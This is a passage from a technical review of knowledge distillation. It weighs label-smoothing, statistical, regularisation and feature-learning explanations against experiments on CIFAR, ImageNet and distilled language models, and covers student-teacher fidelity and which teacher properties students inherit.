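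Weak teachers can also help language models. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Distilling from a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average benchmark score by 1.3%. But the same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting new text. They also picked the best weight to give the teacher separately for each measure, which favours distillation.

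A cleaner test removes the teacher's knowledge altogether. Yuan and colleagues wrote down a "virtual teacher" by hand. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, divides the rest equally and then applies a temperature of 20 or more. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, the correct class gets 1.6% and each of the others 1.0%. A student matches this when its correct logit leads every other logit by 9.2, whatever the image shows. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

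| Network | Trained alone | Label smoothing | Virtual teacher | Real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 69.32% | 70.88% | 71.05% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 70.83% | 72.09% | 72.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.87% | 77.26% | 77.36% | 77.19% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.15% | 79.07% | 79.22% | 78.84% |

The virtual teacher did about as well as a real one, so softness without content can produce about the same gain as distillation. Plain label smoothing produced a gain of that size only for the two larger networks, and about a third of it for the two small ones. Yuan and colleagues tuned the virtual teacher's temperature and weight separately for each network, which may explain part of its lead over label smoothing.

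On Tiny-ImageNet, real teachers beat the virtual teacher for all four networks, though by less than 0.3 points. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.84% to 70.24% with the virtual teacher and to 70.40% with a real one.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) repeats this kind of control on Tiny-ImageNet with ten runs of ResNet-18. Label smoothing and a uniform "teacher" matched or exceeded distillation in accuracy. Only distillation made the student's predictions more like the teacher's, especially where the teacher was wrong. The distilled students learned the content of the soft labels, but in this test it did not make them more accurate than the controls.

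### Which examples get the softer labels

A teacher can be less confident about a blurred photograph than about a clear one, while label smoothing treats them alike. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argue that this difference matters. They treat the soft label as a prior belief about the example's class probabilities, which the true label then updates. If the prior counts for $\beta$ observations and the true label for one, the student's target is

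$$\frac{y + \beta p}{1+\beta},$$

which is ordinary distillation with $w = \beta/(1+\beta)$. Label smoothing uses the same uniform prior for every example, and distillation uses a different one for each.

They distinguish the average softness of a teacher's labels from "confidence diversity", the spread of the probabilities it gives to the correct class across the training set. Over ten generations of self-distillation with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, both increased and test accuracy generally rose. They then trained students of a single teacher at different temperatures. They softened only the teacher's output, so here a very high temperature does turn distillation into label smoothing. Raising the temperature always made the labels softer, but confidence diversity and the students' accuracy both stopped increasing beyond a temperature of about 2.5.

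This is only a correlation, so Zhang and Sabuncu also compared self-distillation with label smoothing at the same average softness. They used a smoothing amount of 0.15 and a teacher weight of 0.4, and adjusted the temperature until the combined target gave the correct class an average probability of about 0.85. Self-distillation was more accurate for every ResNet and DenseNet they tried on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. The result held when they changed the smoothing amount to 0.1 or 0.3.

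The advantage of the teacher's labels could come from information about which examples are hard or about which wrong classes are plausible. To separate these, Zhang and Sabuncu devised "Beta smoothing", which draws a range of smoothing amounts at random and gives the largest to the examples on which the student is least confident. Confidence is measured using a running average of the student's weights. Beta smoothing still divides the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes. It beat label smoothing in all but one of the comparisons, and on the bird photographs it came close to self-distillation. When Zhang and Sabuncu assigned the same range of amounts to examples at random, the results were generally much worse.

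So the teacher contributes, in part, a ranking of examples by difficulty, which contains no information about similarity between classes. Self-distillation usually kept a small lead over Beta smoothing, which could come from a better ranking or from the wrong-class probabilities. Zhang and Sabuncu did not fully tune any of the methods, which may also have affected the sizes of these gaps.

### Scrambling the wrong classes

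Furlanello and colleagues tested the wrong-class probabilities directly. In one experiment they kept the teacher's highest probability for each image and randomly permuted the others. A label that gave "garbage truck" more probability than "carrot" might now do the reverse. In another they discarded the soft labels and trained on hard labels, giving each image a weight in proportion to the teacher's highest probability. This tests whether distillation only makes the student pay less attention to difficult images. The test errors on CIFAR-100 were:

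| DenseNet | Teacher | Ordinary student | Permuted labels | Weighted hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

Ordinary self-distillation lowered the error by 0.99 points on average, compared with 0.38 for permuted labels and 0.11 for weighted hard labels. Furlanello and colleagues stress that the permuted labels still helped every network, so information about specific wrong classes cannot be the whole explanation. But permuting the labels removed about 60% of the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only softness matters.

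The 60% figure is rough. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, and permuting a label adds false information as well as removing true information, so a neutral label might have done better. The teachers also ran at temperature 1, where a network that has fitted its training images assigns little probability to the wrong classes, so the labels were not very soft to begin with.

### Untrained teachers

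Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, went further and used untrained teachers with random weights, whose outputs contain no learned information about the classes. The student had the same architecture and was trained, without labels, only to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the training images. Its starting weights were almost identical to the teacher's, mixed with fresh random weights by a factor of about $10^{-10}$.

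Since neither network could classify anything, Sarnthein and colleagues measured the quality of their features with a linear probe. They froze the network, trained a single linear layer on its features using the true labels, and recorded the accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Raw pixels | Random teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 39.02% | 35.50% | 46.02% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 39.02% | 36.55% | 51.98% |
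| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 14.07% | 11.58% | 21.50% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 14.07% | 12.05% | 26.62% |

The student's features were better than both the teacher's and the raw pixels. Training on more images improved them further, while training on random noise brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the images. Students trained on Tiny-ImageNet did equally well when probed on CIFAR-10, so the features were not specific to one dataset. A student that started from independent random weights also improved on its teacher, though by less.

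The student started very close to the teacher's weights, which reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly, but training moved it some distance away to a different minimum with better features. Sarnthein and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, the tendency of the training process itself to reach certain solutions. The students also resembled networks after one or two epochs of ordinary training. In both cases, researchers could remove most of the weights and retrain the rest with little loss of accuracy.

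The experiment shows that copying another network can improve a student's features without any knowledge of the classes. It is weak evidence of how large this effect is in ordinary distillation. The 46% accuracy is far below the 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 with labels, and the better features might add nothing once the student also learns from a trained teacher. The result also doesn't favour softness over content, because a random teacher's output, unlike a uniform label, varies with the image, and the student could not have learned anything about images without that variation.

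### Why a smoothed teacher can teach worse

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its student less accurate. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained on hard labels with dropout (a regulariser that randomly switches off neurons) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. If softness were all that mattered, the teacher trained with label smoothing should have produced a student at least as good as the other one.

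They then compared methods at matched softness on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 as the teacher and AlexNet, an older and less accurate design, as the student. They measured softness as the average probability the targets gave to wrong classes. At every temperature tested, students of a teacher trained on hard labels beat students trained with label smoothing. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than students trained with label smoothing directly, and sometimes did worse, although smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

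Müller and colleagues explain this by what smoothing does to the teacher's last hidden layer. Each class $k$ has a vector of output weights $w_k$, which they call its template. The logit for class $k$ is high when the layer's activations $x$ are close to the template, because

$$\|x-w_k\|^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k,$$

and the first and last terms are about the same for every class. Label smoothing asks for equal probabilities on all the wrong classes, so it pushes each training example to the same distance from every wrong template. The examples of a class then collapse into a tight cluster. A teacher trained on hard labels has no such constraint, and its examples stay spread out. One poodle can remain closer to the template for a tench (a fish) than another poodle does, and the teacher's soft labels pass this on.

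They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which of 600 training images produced it. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to just above $\log 2$. At exactly $\log 2$, the only information left is which of the two classes the image belongs to, which the hard label already provides.

Later work disputes how general the harm is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of smoothed teachers fit the teacher's labels less closely in training but do as well or better on validation images. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, trace the disagreement to temperature. They find that smoothed teachers lose their benefit at higher temperatures, through an effect they call systematic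 diffusion, and recommend using them at low temperatures. Smoothed teachers are therefore not always worse, but the matched comparison on CIFAR-10 is still evidence that equally soft labels can have different effects.

### Students with less data than their teacher

In the image experiments with trained teachers, the student learned from the same dataset as the teacher, and most gains in accuracy were a few points or less. Gains that small make it hard to distinguish between the explanations. Lanzillotta and colleagues produced much larger gains by giving the student only a fraction of the teacher's data.

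They trained a teacher on the full dataset, then trained their matched pairs of students, one on true labels and one on soft labels, on the same subset of it. Each experiment used five random seeds. For label smoothing they used Yuan and colleagues' virtual teacher with a weight of 0.1. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with gains in percentage points over training alone:

| Share of the teacher's data | Trained alone | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
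|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | +0.48 | +9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| 20% | 53.21% | +0.48 | +16.72 |
| 40% | 65.66% | +0.60 | +8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | +0.47 | +2.12 |

With a tenth of the data, distillation raised accuracy from 35.4% to 60.8%. A student trained alone would need roughly three times as many images to match that. Label smoothing gained only about half a point at every data fraction, which is about how much accuracy varied between seeds. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered accuracy slightly at every fraction below 100%, while distillation gained 6.0 points with 10% of the data and 1.5 with all of it. On ImageNet, the largest gains were about 15 points, and for language models trained on books they were about 10 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error).

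Müller and colleagues and Zhang and Sabuncu had matched the two methods for softness, but this comparison did not. Stronger smoothing might have gained somewhat more, but it is very unlikely to have gained 25 points, because a uniform label contains no information about images the student has not seen.

Distillation needed less data but not always less computation, because the teacher also has to process every example. In two of three tests with small language models, distillation needed more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance.

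Softness did matter in these experiments. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and higher ones gave larger gains, particularly when data was scarce. Replacing the teacher's soft labels with hard labels for its top class reduced the gain, again mostly when data was scarce. They conclude that the smoothness of the labels is critical, but the virtual teacher's labels are also smooth and produced almost no gain. A better reading is that softness is necessary because it makes the content available. A teacher that has fitted its training images gives nearly all of them the correct top class, so its hard labels are almost the same as the true ones.

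### Features, fidelity and the crossover point

Lanzillotta and colleagues also looked for signs that students were acquiring the teacher's knowledge. They used a standard score, centred kernel alignment, to measure how well two networks agree on the similarities between pairs of inputs, which He and Ozay's students learned to match. On images, distilled students agreed with their teacher more than label-trained students did, especially with little data, and larger gains in accuracy went with closer agreement. Distilled students with different seeds also resembled one another more than any other pairs of students did.

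They then froze each student's features and trained a new final classification layer on the full dataset. The distilled students kept their advantage, so distillation had improved the features and not just the final layer.

In language models, by contrast, the features of distilled students often matched the teacher's less closely than those of students trained on labels, yet the distilled students still made better predictions. Feature matching therefore cannot explain how distillation works in general, though it may be part of the mechanism for images.

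Fidelity, measured as top-1 agreement with the teacher on test data, also rose with the gain in accuracy. The correlation held across datasets and data fractions, although agreement always stayed below 100%. Stanton and colleagues had found that closer copying need not help when student and teacher have the same data. The correlation is less informative than it looks because two correct answers always agree, so a teacher that is right on 74% of images will agree more often with a student that is right on 61% than with one that is right on 35%. Temperature also complicates the link between fidelity and generalisation, since higher temperatures made students generalise better but agree less with the teacher on the training data.

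The advantage of distillation shrinks as the student gets more data, and beyond some point training on the true labels works better. Lanzillotta and colleagues observed this on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with about six million images, which let them give students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had. Distilled students levelled off slightly above the teacher's accuracy, while students trained on the true labels kept improving. The statistical account predicts this, since more data removes the student's variance but not the teacher's bias.

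In self-distillation, the crossover came when the student had about as much data as the teacher. It came earlier when the student was larger than its teacher. A CIFAR-10 student with 77 times as many parameters reached it at about 70% of the teacher's data, and a language model with four times as many reached it at about 8%. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that the crossover point is inversely proportional to this ratio of sizes, but their figures do not fit that rule. If the crossover is at 100% for equal sizes, it should be at about 1% for the CIFAR-10 student and 25% for the language model. The direction of the effect is plausible, because a larger student can surpass a small teacher with less data.

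### How much depends on data the student never saw

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that their results disprove the view of distillation as label smoothing. That view does fail as a full account, because it ignores the content of the labels and so cannot explain why one kind of soft label gives a gain of 25 points and another gives 0.4.

But at 10% of CIFAR-100, the student has 5,000 images, while its teacher learned from 50,000. The soft labels indirectly give the student some of what the teacher learned from the other 45,000, just as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise a 3 from labels on other digits. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) likewise reports that soft labels can leak a teacher's knowledge of held-out data. In another of Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments, the teachers' extra knowledge came from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection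 of photographs. Distillation raised accuracy from 35.8% to 41.4% on a set of 1,020 flower photographs. On 75,750 photographs of food, it lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 75.1%, because the student had enough data to do better without the teacher.

Researchers were first puzzled by self-distillation on equal data, where the teacher has seen no examples that the student lacks. Only the last row of the CIFAR-100 table addresses this case. There, distillation gained 2.1 points and smoothing 0.5, a difference well outside the variation between seeds. (The appendix lists the largest CIFAR-100 subset as 96% of the data, so even this row may include a little data unseen by the student.) Yuan and colleagues had tested the same network on the same dataset with the same kind of virtual teacher, and found a gain of 1.5 points, slightly more than with their real teacher. The two groups used different real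 teachers and may have weighted the virtual one differently. How much content contributes on equal data is therefore still unsettled, though the matched comparisons by Müller and colleagues and by Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that it contributes something.

The missing control is a teacher trained on the same small subset as its student. Zhang and Sabuncu ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the training set for teacher and student together. Self-distillation again helped most when data was scarce, so the teacher's exposure to data the student had not seen may not explain the whole pattern. They did not include label smoothing in that test. They took the result as a sign that distillation is a form of regularisation, because the benefits of regularisation usually shrink as data grows.

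## Must a student match its teacher to gain from it?

A student trained on soft labels alone is trained only to reproduce its teacher's probabilities. A perfect copy would gain nothing in self-distillation but a great deal from a much better teacher, such as an ensemble. The plausibility of all four explanations therefore depends partly on how closely real students copy their teachers and whether the closest copies are also the most accurate.

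### Measuring fidelity

Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity on test data in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which teacher and student rank the same class first. Predictive divergence compares all the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_j(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q_j(x_i)},$$

where $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ the student's. It is zero only if the two are identical. Suppose a teacher gives a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. A student with 0.99 and 0.01 agrees on the top class, but the divergence is 0.78. A student with 0.49 and 0.51 disagrees, yet its divergence is only 0.09.

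Agreement between student and teacher is easy to misread, because even unrelated networks agree whenever both are right. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$, both are right on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, so networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% agree on at least 70% of inputs. Networks with accuracies of 55% and 95% agree on at most 60%, because they disagree whenever only one is right.

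To separate copying from shared accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way on a different teacher's outputs and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. On CIFAR-100 it often agreed nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did, which means that much of the apparent copying came from both models being accurate.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* uses another control, a network that starts from the teacher's initial weights but trains on hard labels with the examples in a different order. With ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the control disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images and the distilled student on 15.1%. The teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and ran at temperature 1, so its soft labels were almost identical to hard labels and gave the student little extra information.

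Strong data augmentation lowered the teacher's training accuracy to 84%. The student then had lower disagreement than the control (13.6% versus 19.6%) but almost the same accuracy (64.2% versus 64.0%).

### How closely students match

On an easy task, a student can copy its teacher almost perfectly. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on just 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85% test accuracy. They then distilled it into a second network with the same architecture, using 60,000 digits and up to 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test digits. Since the teacher got about 15% of those digits wrong, the student must have copied most of its mistakes too, and it was no more accurate than the teacher.

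On CIFAR-100, the student matched its teacher much less closely. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into a network with the same architecture. They had no more real images, so they added synthetic ones from a generative model to the student's training set. As they added more, the student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose but stayed below 80%, while its accuracy fell from above the teacher's towards the teacher's level. When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, agreement and accuracy both rose, though accuracy rose only slightly.

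These results are consistent because closer copying moves the student's accuracy towards the teacher's, which lowers it in self-distillation and raises it when the teacher is better. The same reasoning explains why Lanzillotta and colleagues found that fidelity correlated with gain when data was limited, since a student trained alone on little data is much less accurate than the teacher.

Stanton and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and with a recurrent network on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative:

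| Dataset | Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Students were more accurate than single-network teachers but less accurate than ensemble teachers. Larger ensembles were easier for students to match, perhaps because averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with its teacher kept rising as the ensemble grew to twelve networks, but its accuracy barely improved after four.

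### Why the match is poor

A student might fail to match its teacher because it is too small, because its training images don't determine how the teacher behaves on other images, or because matching weights exist but training doesn't find them.

The student's size is not the main cause of the mismatch, because a student of the same design as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights. When the teacher was an ensemble, making the student about twice as deep raised agreement by at most two or three percentage points. The problem is also not limited to ResNets, since VGG-16 students of a VGG-16 ensemble reached at most 85% agreement.

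Stanton and colleagues tested how the choice of images affects distillation by applying many kinds of data augmentation while distilling an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks. Ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% agreement between student and teacher at temperature 4. Mixup, in which the teacher labels weighted averages of two images, gave the highest agreement, but only about 86%. The settings that produced the most accurate students did not produce the most faithful ones. Adding random noise images or photographs of house numbers reduced both accuracy and fidelity.

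A student usually trains on the same images as its teacher, which may hide how the teacher behaves on new ones. Stanton and colleagues therefore split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the teachers on one half. Students trained on the other half agreed more with their teachers but were less accurate. A likely reason is that a teacher labels its own training images almost perfectly but makes many errors on new ones, and the student copies those errors. Students trained on both halves did best on both measures, but still agreed with their teachers on only about 85% of test images.

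The remaining possible explanation is optimisation, because a student trained as intended should at least match its teacher on the images it trains on. ResNet-56 students did so almost perfectly when those images were flipped and cropped. But any teacher and student that both classify nearly every training image correctly will agree on nearly all of them, so this is weak evidence that the student matched the teacher's smaller probabilities. Agreement was lower on harder training sets. A self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on 95% of its training data when 50,000 synthetic images were used, and on only 60% when Stanton and colleagues combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes.

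They examined the failure more closely with ResNet-20, which is too small to fit all of CIFAR-100. The self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Only about two points of that increase came after epoch 1,000. The longer runs also dropped weight decay, so training time may not account for the whole improvement. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, lowered agreement.

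Next they started students part of the way towards the answer, at

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's final weights and $\theta_{\text{random}}$ a set of random ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student settled in a different region of the loss surface, where the loss was higher and agreement low. At 0.375 and above, it ended in the teacher's region and matched the teacher almost fully. So a matching solution exists, and training keeps the student there if it starts close enough, but does not find it from a random start.

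Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no such difference. Over ten runs, these students agreed with their teachers on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with new random weights. Predictive divergence was also the same (0.84), and Stanton and colleagues saw no change in accuracy. Only the internal activations of students and teachers were slightly more alike.

In *A Functional Perspective*, all students start with the same initial weights as their teachers, and distillation still raised accuracy on recordings of spoken words from 87.0% to 88.7%. This fits poorly with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, in which such students should gain little.

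Defenders can reply that the order of the examples also affects what a network learns. The control for that experiment had the teacher's starting weights but disagreed with the teacher on 14% of recordings, so the two may have learned different features. But training on uniform soft labels worked even better, at 89.2%, so the gain need not have come from the teacher's features.

### Exaggerated confidence

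Copying a teacher poorly could help a student if the deviations were useful. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) argue in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that students do deviate in useful ways, and that the same process can produce both the deviations and the gain in accuracy.

For each input, they took the class the teacher ranked first and compared the two networks' confidence in it on the scale

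$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6. If the student copied perfectly, plotting its values against the teacher's would give a straight line with slope 1. A steeper slope means that the student exaggerates the differences in the teacher's confidence.

They examined more than 25 combinations of data, teacher and student. The 18 image tests used ResNet and MobileNet networks on four datasets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. In all 18, when the teacher had low confidence on a test image, the student had even less. The same pattern appeared on the training images in 13 of the 18. For ResNet-56 self-distillation on CIFAR-100, the slope over the least confident quarter of images was 1.26 on training images and 1.22 on test images. The pattern persisted when they trained the student more than twice as long.

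Text classifiers (RoBERTa networks) behaved differently. Many students were more confident than their teachers where those teachers were already confident, but the slope on test data exceeded 1 in only seven of twelve cases. Four cases where teacher and student differed in size showed no clear pattern.

The test-set result for images may partly reflect the choice of class. It was measured on the class to which the teacher gives the highest probability, and any other network will tend to give that class a lower probability, especially where the teacher is wrong. When Nagarajan and colleagues used the true class instead, the effect on test images became much weaker and in some cases disappeared. The training-set result is better evidence, because the teacher's top class there is nearly always the labelled one.

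### Learning the leading directions first

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In linear regression from zero weights, training for time $t$ learns a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of the full solution along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. (Here $\lambda$ measures how much the inputs vary in that direction.) If a teacher stops at time $T$ and its student trains on the teacher's predictions for time $\tilde t$, the student's share is

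$$\big(1-e^{-\lambda \tilde t}\big)\big(1-e^{-\lambda T}\big).$$

If a leading direction has $\lambda = 1$ and a weak one has $\lambda = 0.1$, a teacher that stops at time 3 has learned 0.95 of the first and 0.26 of the second. After the same training time, its student has learned 0.90 and 0.07. The student has learned less of the weak direction than stopping the teacher earlier would explain. When the teacher had learned 0.90 of the leading direction, it had already learned 0.21 of the weak one, three times the student's share. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever the two networks have learned the same share of the stronger direction, the student has learned less of the weaker one.

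The theorem resembles Mobahi and colleagues' result, with limited training time in place of their penalty. If teacher and student both train for long enough, every share approaches 1 and the effect disappears.

Cross-entropy training showed a similar tendency in two small networks, one on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and colleagues tracked the first-layer weights during training by projecting them onto randomly chosen pairs of data directions. In nearly every pair, the student favoured the leading direction more strongly than the teacher did. Their evidence for later layers is only preliminary.

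A network fits mislabelled examples mainly through weak directions, so a student that neglects those directions should fit such examples less well. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by changing 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels at random. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. Test accuracy rose from 69.8% for the teacher to 72.7% for the student. The student corrected the labels further than the teacher had, which an exact copy would not have done.

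On ordinary data, exaggeration is a poor guide to how much a student gains. In these three cases of self-distillation it was about equally strong:

| Dataset and network | Slope on test data | Teacher's training accuracy | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 1.22 | 99.97% | 72.52% | 74.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.20 | 98.62% | 66.00% | 66.44% |
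| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.22 | 78.0% | 69.35% | 69.35% |

Nagarajan and colleagues think the teacher has to fit its training labels well for distillation to help. Otherwise it has not yet learned some important directions, and the student neglects them even more. To test this, they trained one ResNet-56 teacher that fitted all of CIFAR-100 and another that fitted only half. Distillation from the first teacher helped the student, while distillation from the second hurt it. Switching the student to the true labels midway through training hurt with the first teacher and helped with the second.

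Their text results mostly fit this explanation. Of six self-distilled RoBERTa students, the only one to improve (by 0.6 points) had a teacher that had fitted every training example. Four got worse, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. One exception is a MobileNet student on Tiny-ImageNet, which gained half a point although its teacher's training accuracy was only 89%. In the ImageNet test, the teacher's weight in the loss was 0.1 instead of 1, which may also have limited the gain.

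### Agreement in language models

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) looked for a link between fidelity and performance in language models. Their students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and learned from larger models of the same family, Qwen-2.5 or LLaMA-3. They compared each of three kinds of distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, using 19 tests of mathematics, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. One of the three kinds trains the student on the teacher's written answers rather than its probabilities.

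Distillation helped small students most. The best method raised the smallest Qwen model's average mathematics score by about 10 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 0.2 points.

Agreement here means giving the same final answer as the teacher. To compare the reasoning that led to the answer, Ramesh and colleagues used BLEU, a score for overlap in wording. These are the rank correlations with student performance on the six mathematics tests:

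| Test | Agreement with teacher | Overlap in reasoning | Student size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| AddSub | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.64 |
| GSM8K | −0.33 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| MultiArith | −0.63 | −0.25 | −0.83 |
| SVAMP | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| SingleEq | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.59 |

Ramesh and colleagues describe the link between agreement and performance in mathematics as statistically insignificant, but the correlations for MultiArith and SVAMP are significant and negative. On the eight commonsense tests, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Overlap in reasoning did not correlate significantly with performance on any test.

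The negative correlations do not show that copying does harm. "Performance" in the table probably means the gain over fine-tuning, since it correlates negatively with size even though larger models score higher on these tests. If so, size could also produce the negative correlation between performance and agreement, and Ramesh and colleagues describe no control for it. On MultiArith, the 7-billion-parameter student and its teacher were each right at least 96% of the time, so they had to agree on at least 92% of questions, and the student had almost nothing left to gain. The smallest student agreed with the same teacher on 85% of questions and gained 10 to 15 points.

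The teacher's outputs can still matter when the correlations are weak. When Ramesh and colleagues added strong random noise to a teacher's logits, the smallest student's average mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

### What low fidelity rules out

The missing-features account is compatible with poor fidelity in self-distillation. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the student keeps its own features and adds the teacher's, so it should differ from its teacher by correcting some of the teacher's errors. The amount of disagreement is harder to explain. A student that is two points more accurate than its teacher needs to differ from it on only 2% of images, but Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 students differed on 23%. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that students made new mistakes while correcting old ones, which combining the two feature sets does not predict. When the teacher is an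 ensemble, the theorem predicts that the student will agree with it on nearly every input, but real students disagree more often than that.

Nagarajan and colleagues also object that better feature learning probably happens early in training, whereas they saw gains on CIFAR-100 even when distillation began late. This objection is weak against Allen-Zhu and Li, because in their self-distillation theorem the student finishes training on hard labels before it sees the teacher's labels. Top-1 agreement also can't establish what a student has learned internally, since two networks can give different outputs and still share features or be unaffected by the same changes to an image.

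On the statistical account, a student gains by getting close to the true class probabilities, which it can do without matching a teacher whose own estimates contain errors. Results with ensembles roughly fit this account, since students that copy the ensemble's better estimates more closely are more accurate, at least up to a point. Self-distillation on clean labels fits less well. Copying the teacher's labels more closely made the CIFAR-100 students worse, which should not happen if those labels helped because they were better estimates. Some other effect, such as averaging out the teacher's errors or extra regularisation, must make the student better than its teacher.

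Only the regularisation account requires a self-distilled student to differ from its teacher, so the fall in accuracy with closer copying supports it. But disagreement alone is weak evidence, because a student stuck in a poor region of the loss surface would also disagree with its teacher. For regularisation to explain the gain, the differences must be simplifications. Nagarajan and colleagues' results on wrong labels and leading directions suggest that they sometimes are, though the proof covers only linear regression and the direct measurements cover only small networks.

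Low fidelity counts most against the simplest optimisation account, in which distillation brings a student to the same solution sooner. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens for models with a single best solution. But Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 students reached a different solution from their teachers' and stayed there for thousands of epochs. Soft labels may still speed up learning, since a student can improve quickly on its way to a different solution.

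## Which properties of the teacher pass to the student

Two networks can disagree on many test images and still rely on the same parts of an image or share a weakness. Ojha, Li and colleagues looked for such similarities between students and teachers in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022). They compared distilled students with students of the same design trained without a teacher, mostly on ImageNet photographs, and averaged two runs of each. Some distilled students learned from the teacher's soft labels at temperature 4. Others learned from its hidden layers, either by copying an intermediate layer or by a contrastive method, which makes the student's and teacher's features more similar for the same image and less similar for images of different classes. All the distilled students also trained on the true labels.

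### Image regions, weaknesses and colours

The first test used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a model's score for a class. On more than half of 5,000 test images, the teacher's map was closer to the distilled student's than to that of a student trained alone. As a control, Ojha and colleagues compared the teacher with two students trained alone from different seeds, and each was the closer match about half the time.

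The second test used adversarial images, which contain pixel changes too small to notice but chosen to make a particular network err. Ojha and colleagues built them using the teacher's weights, kept the roughly 85% that fooled the teacher, and showed these to the students. The table gives the share that also fooled each student:

| Teacher and student | Trained alone | Soft labels | Intermediate layer | Contrastive |
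|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19, VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19, ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| Vision transformer, ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| VGG-19, VGG-11 (images built against another network) | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

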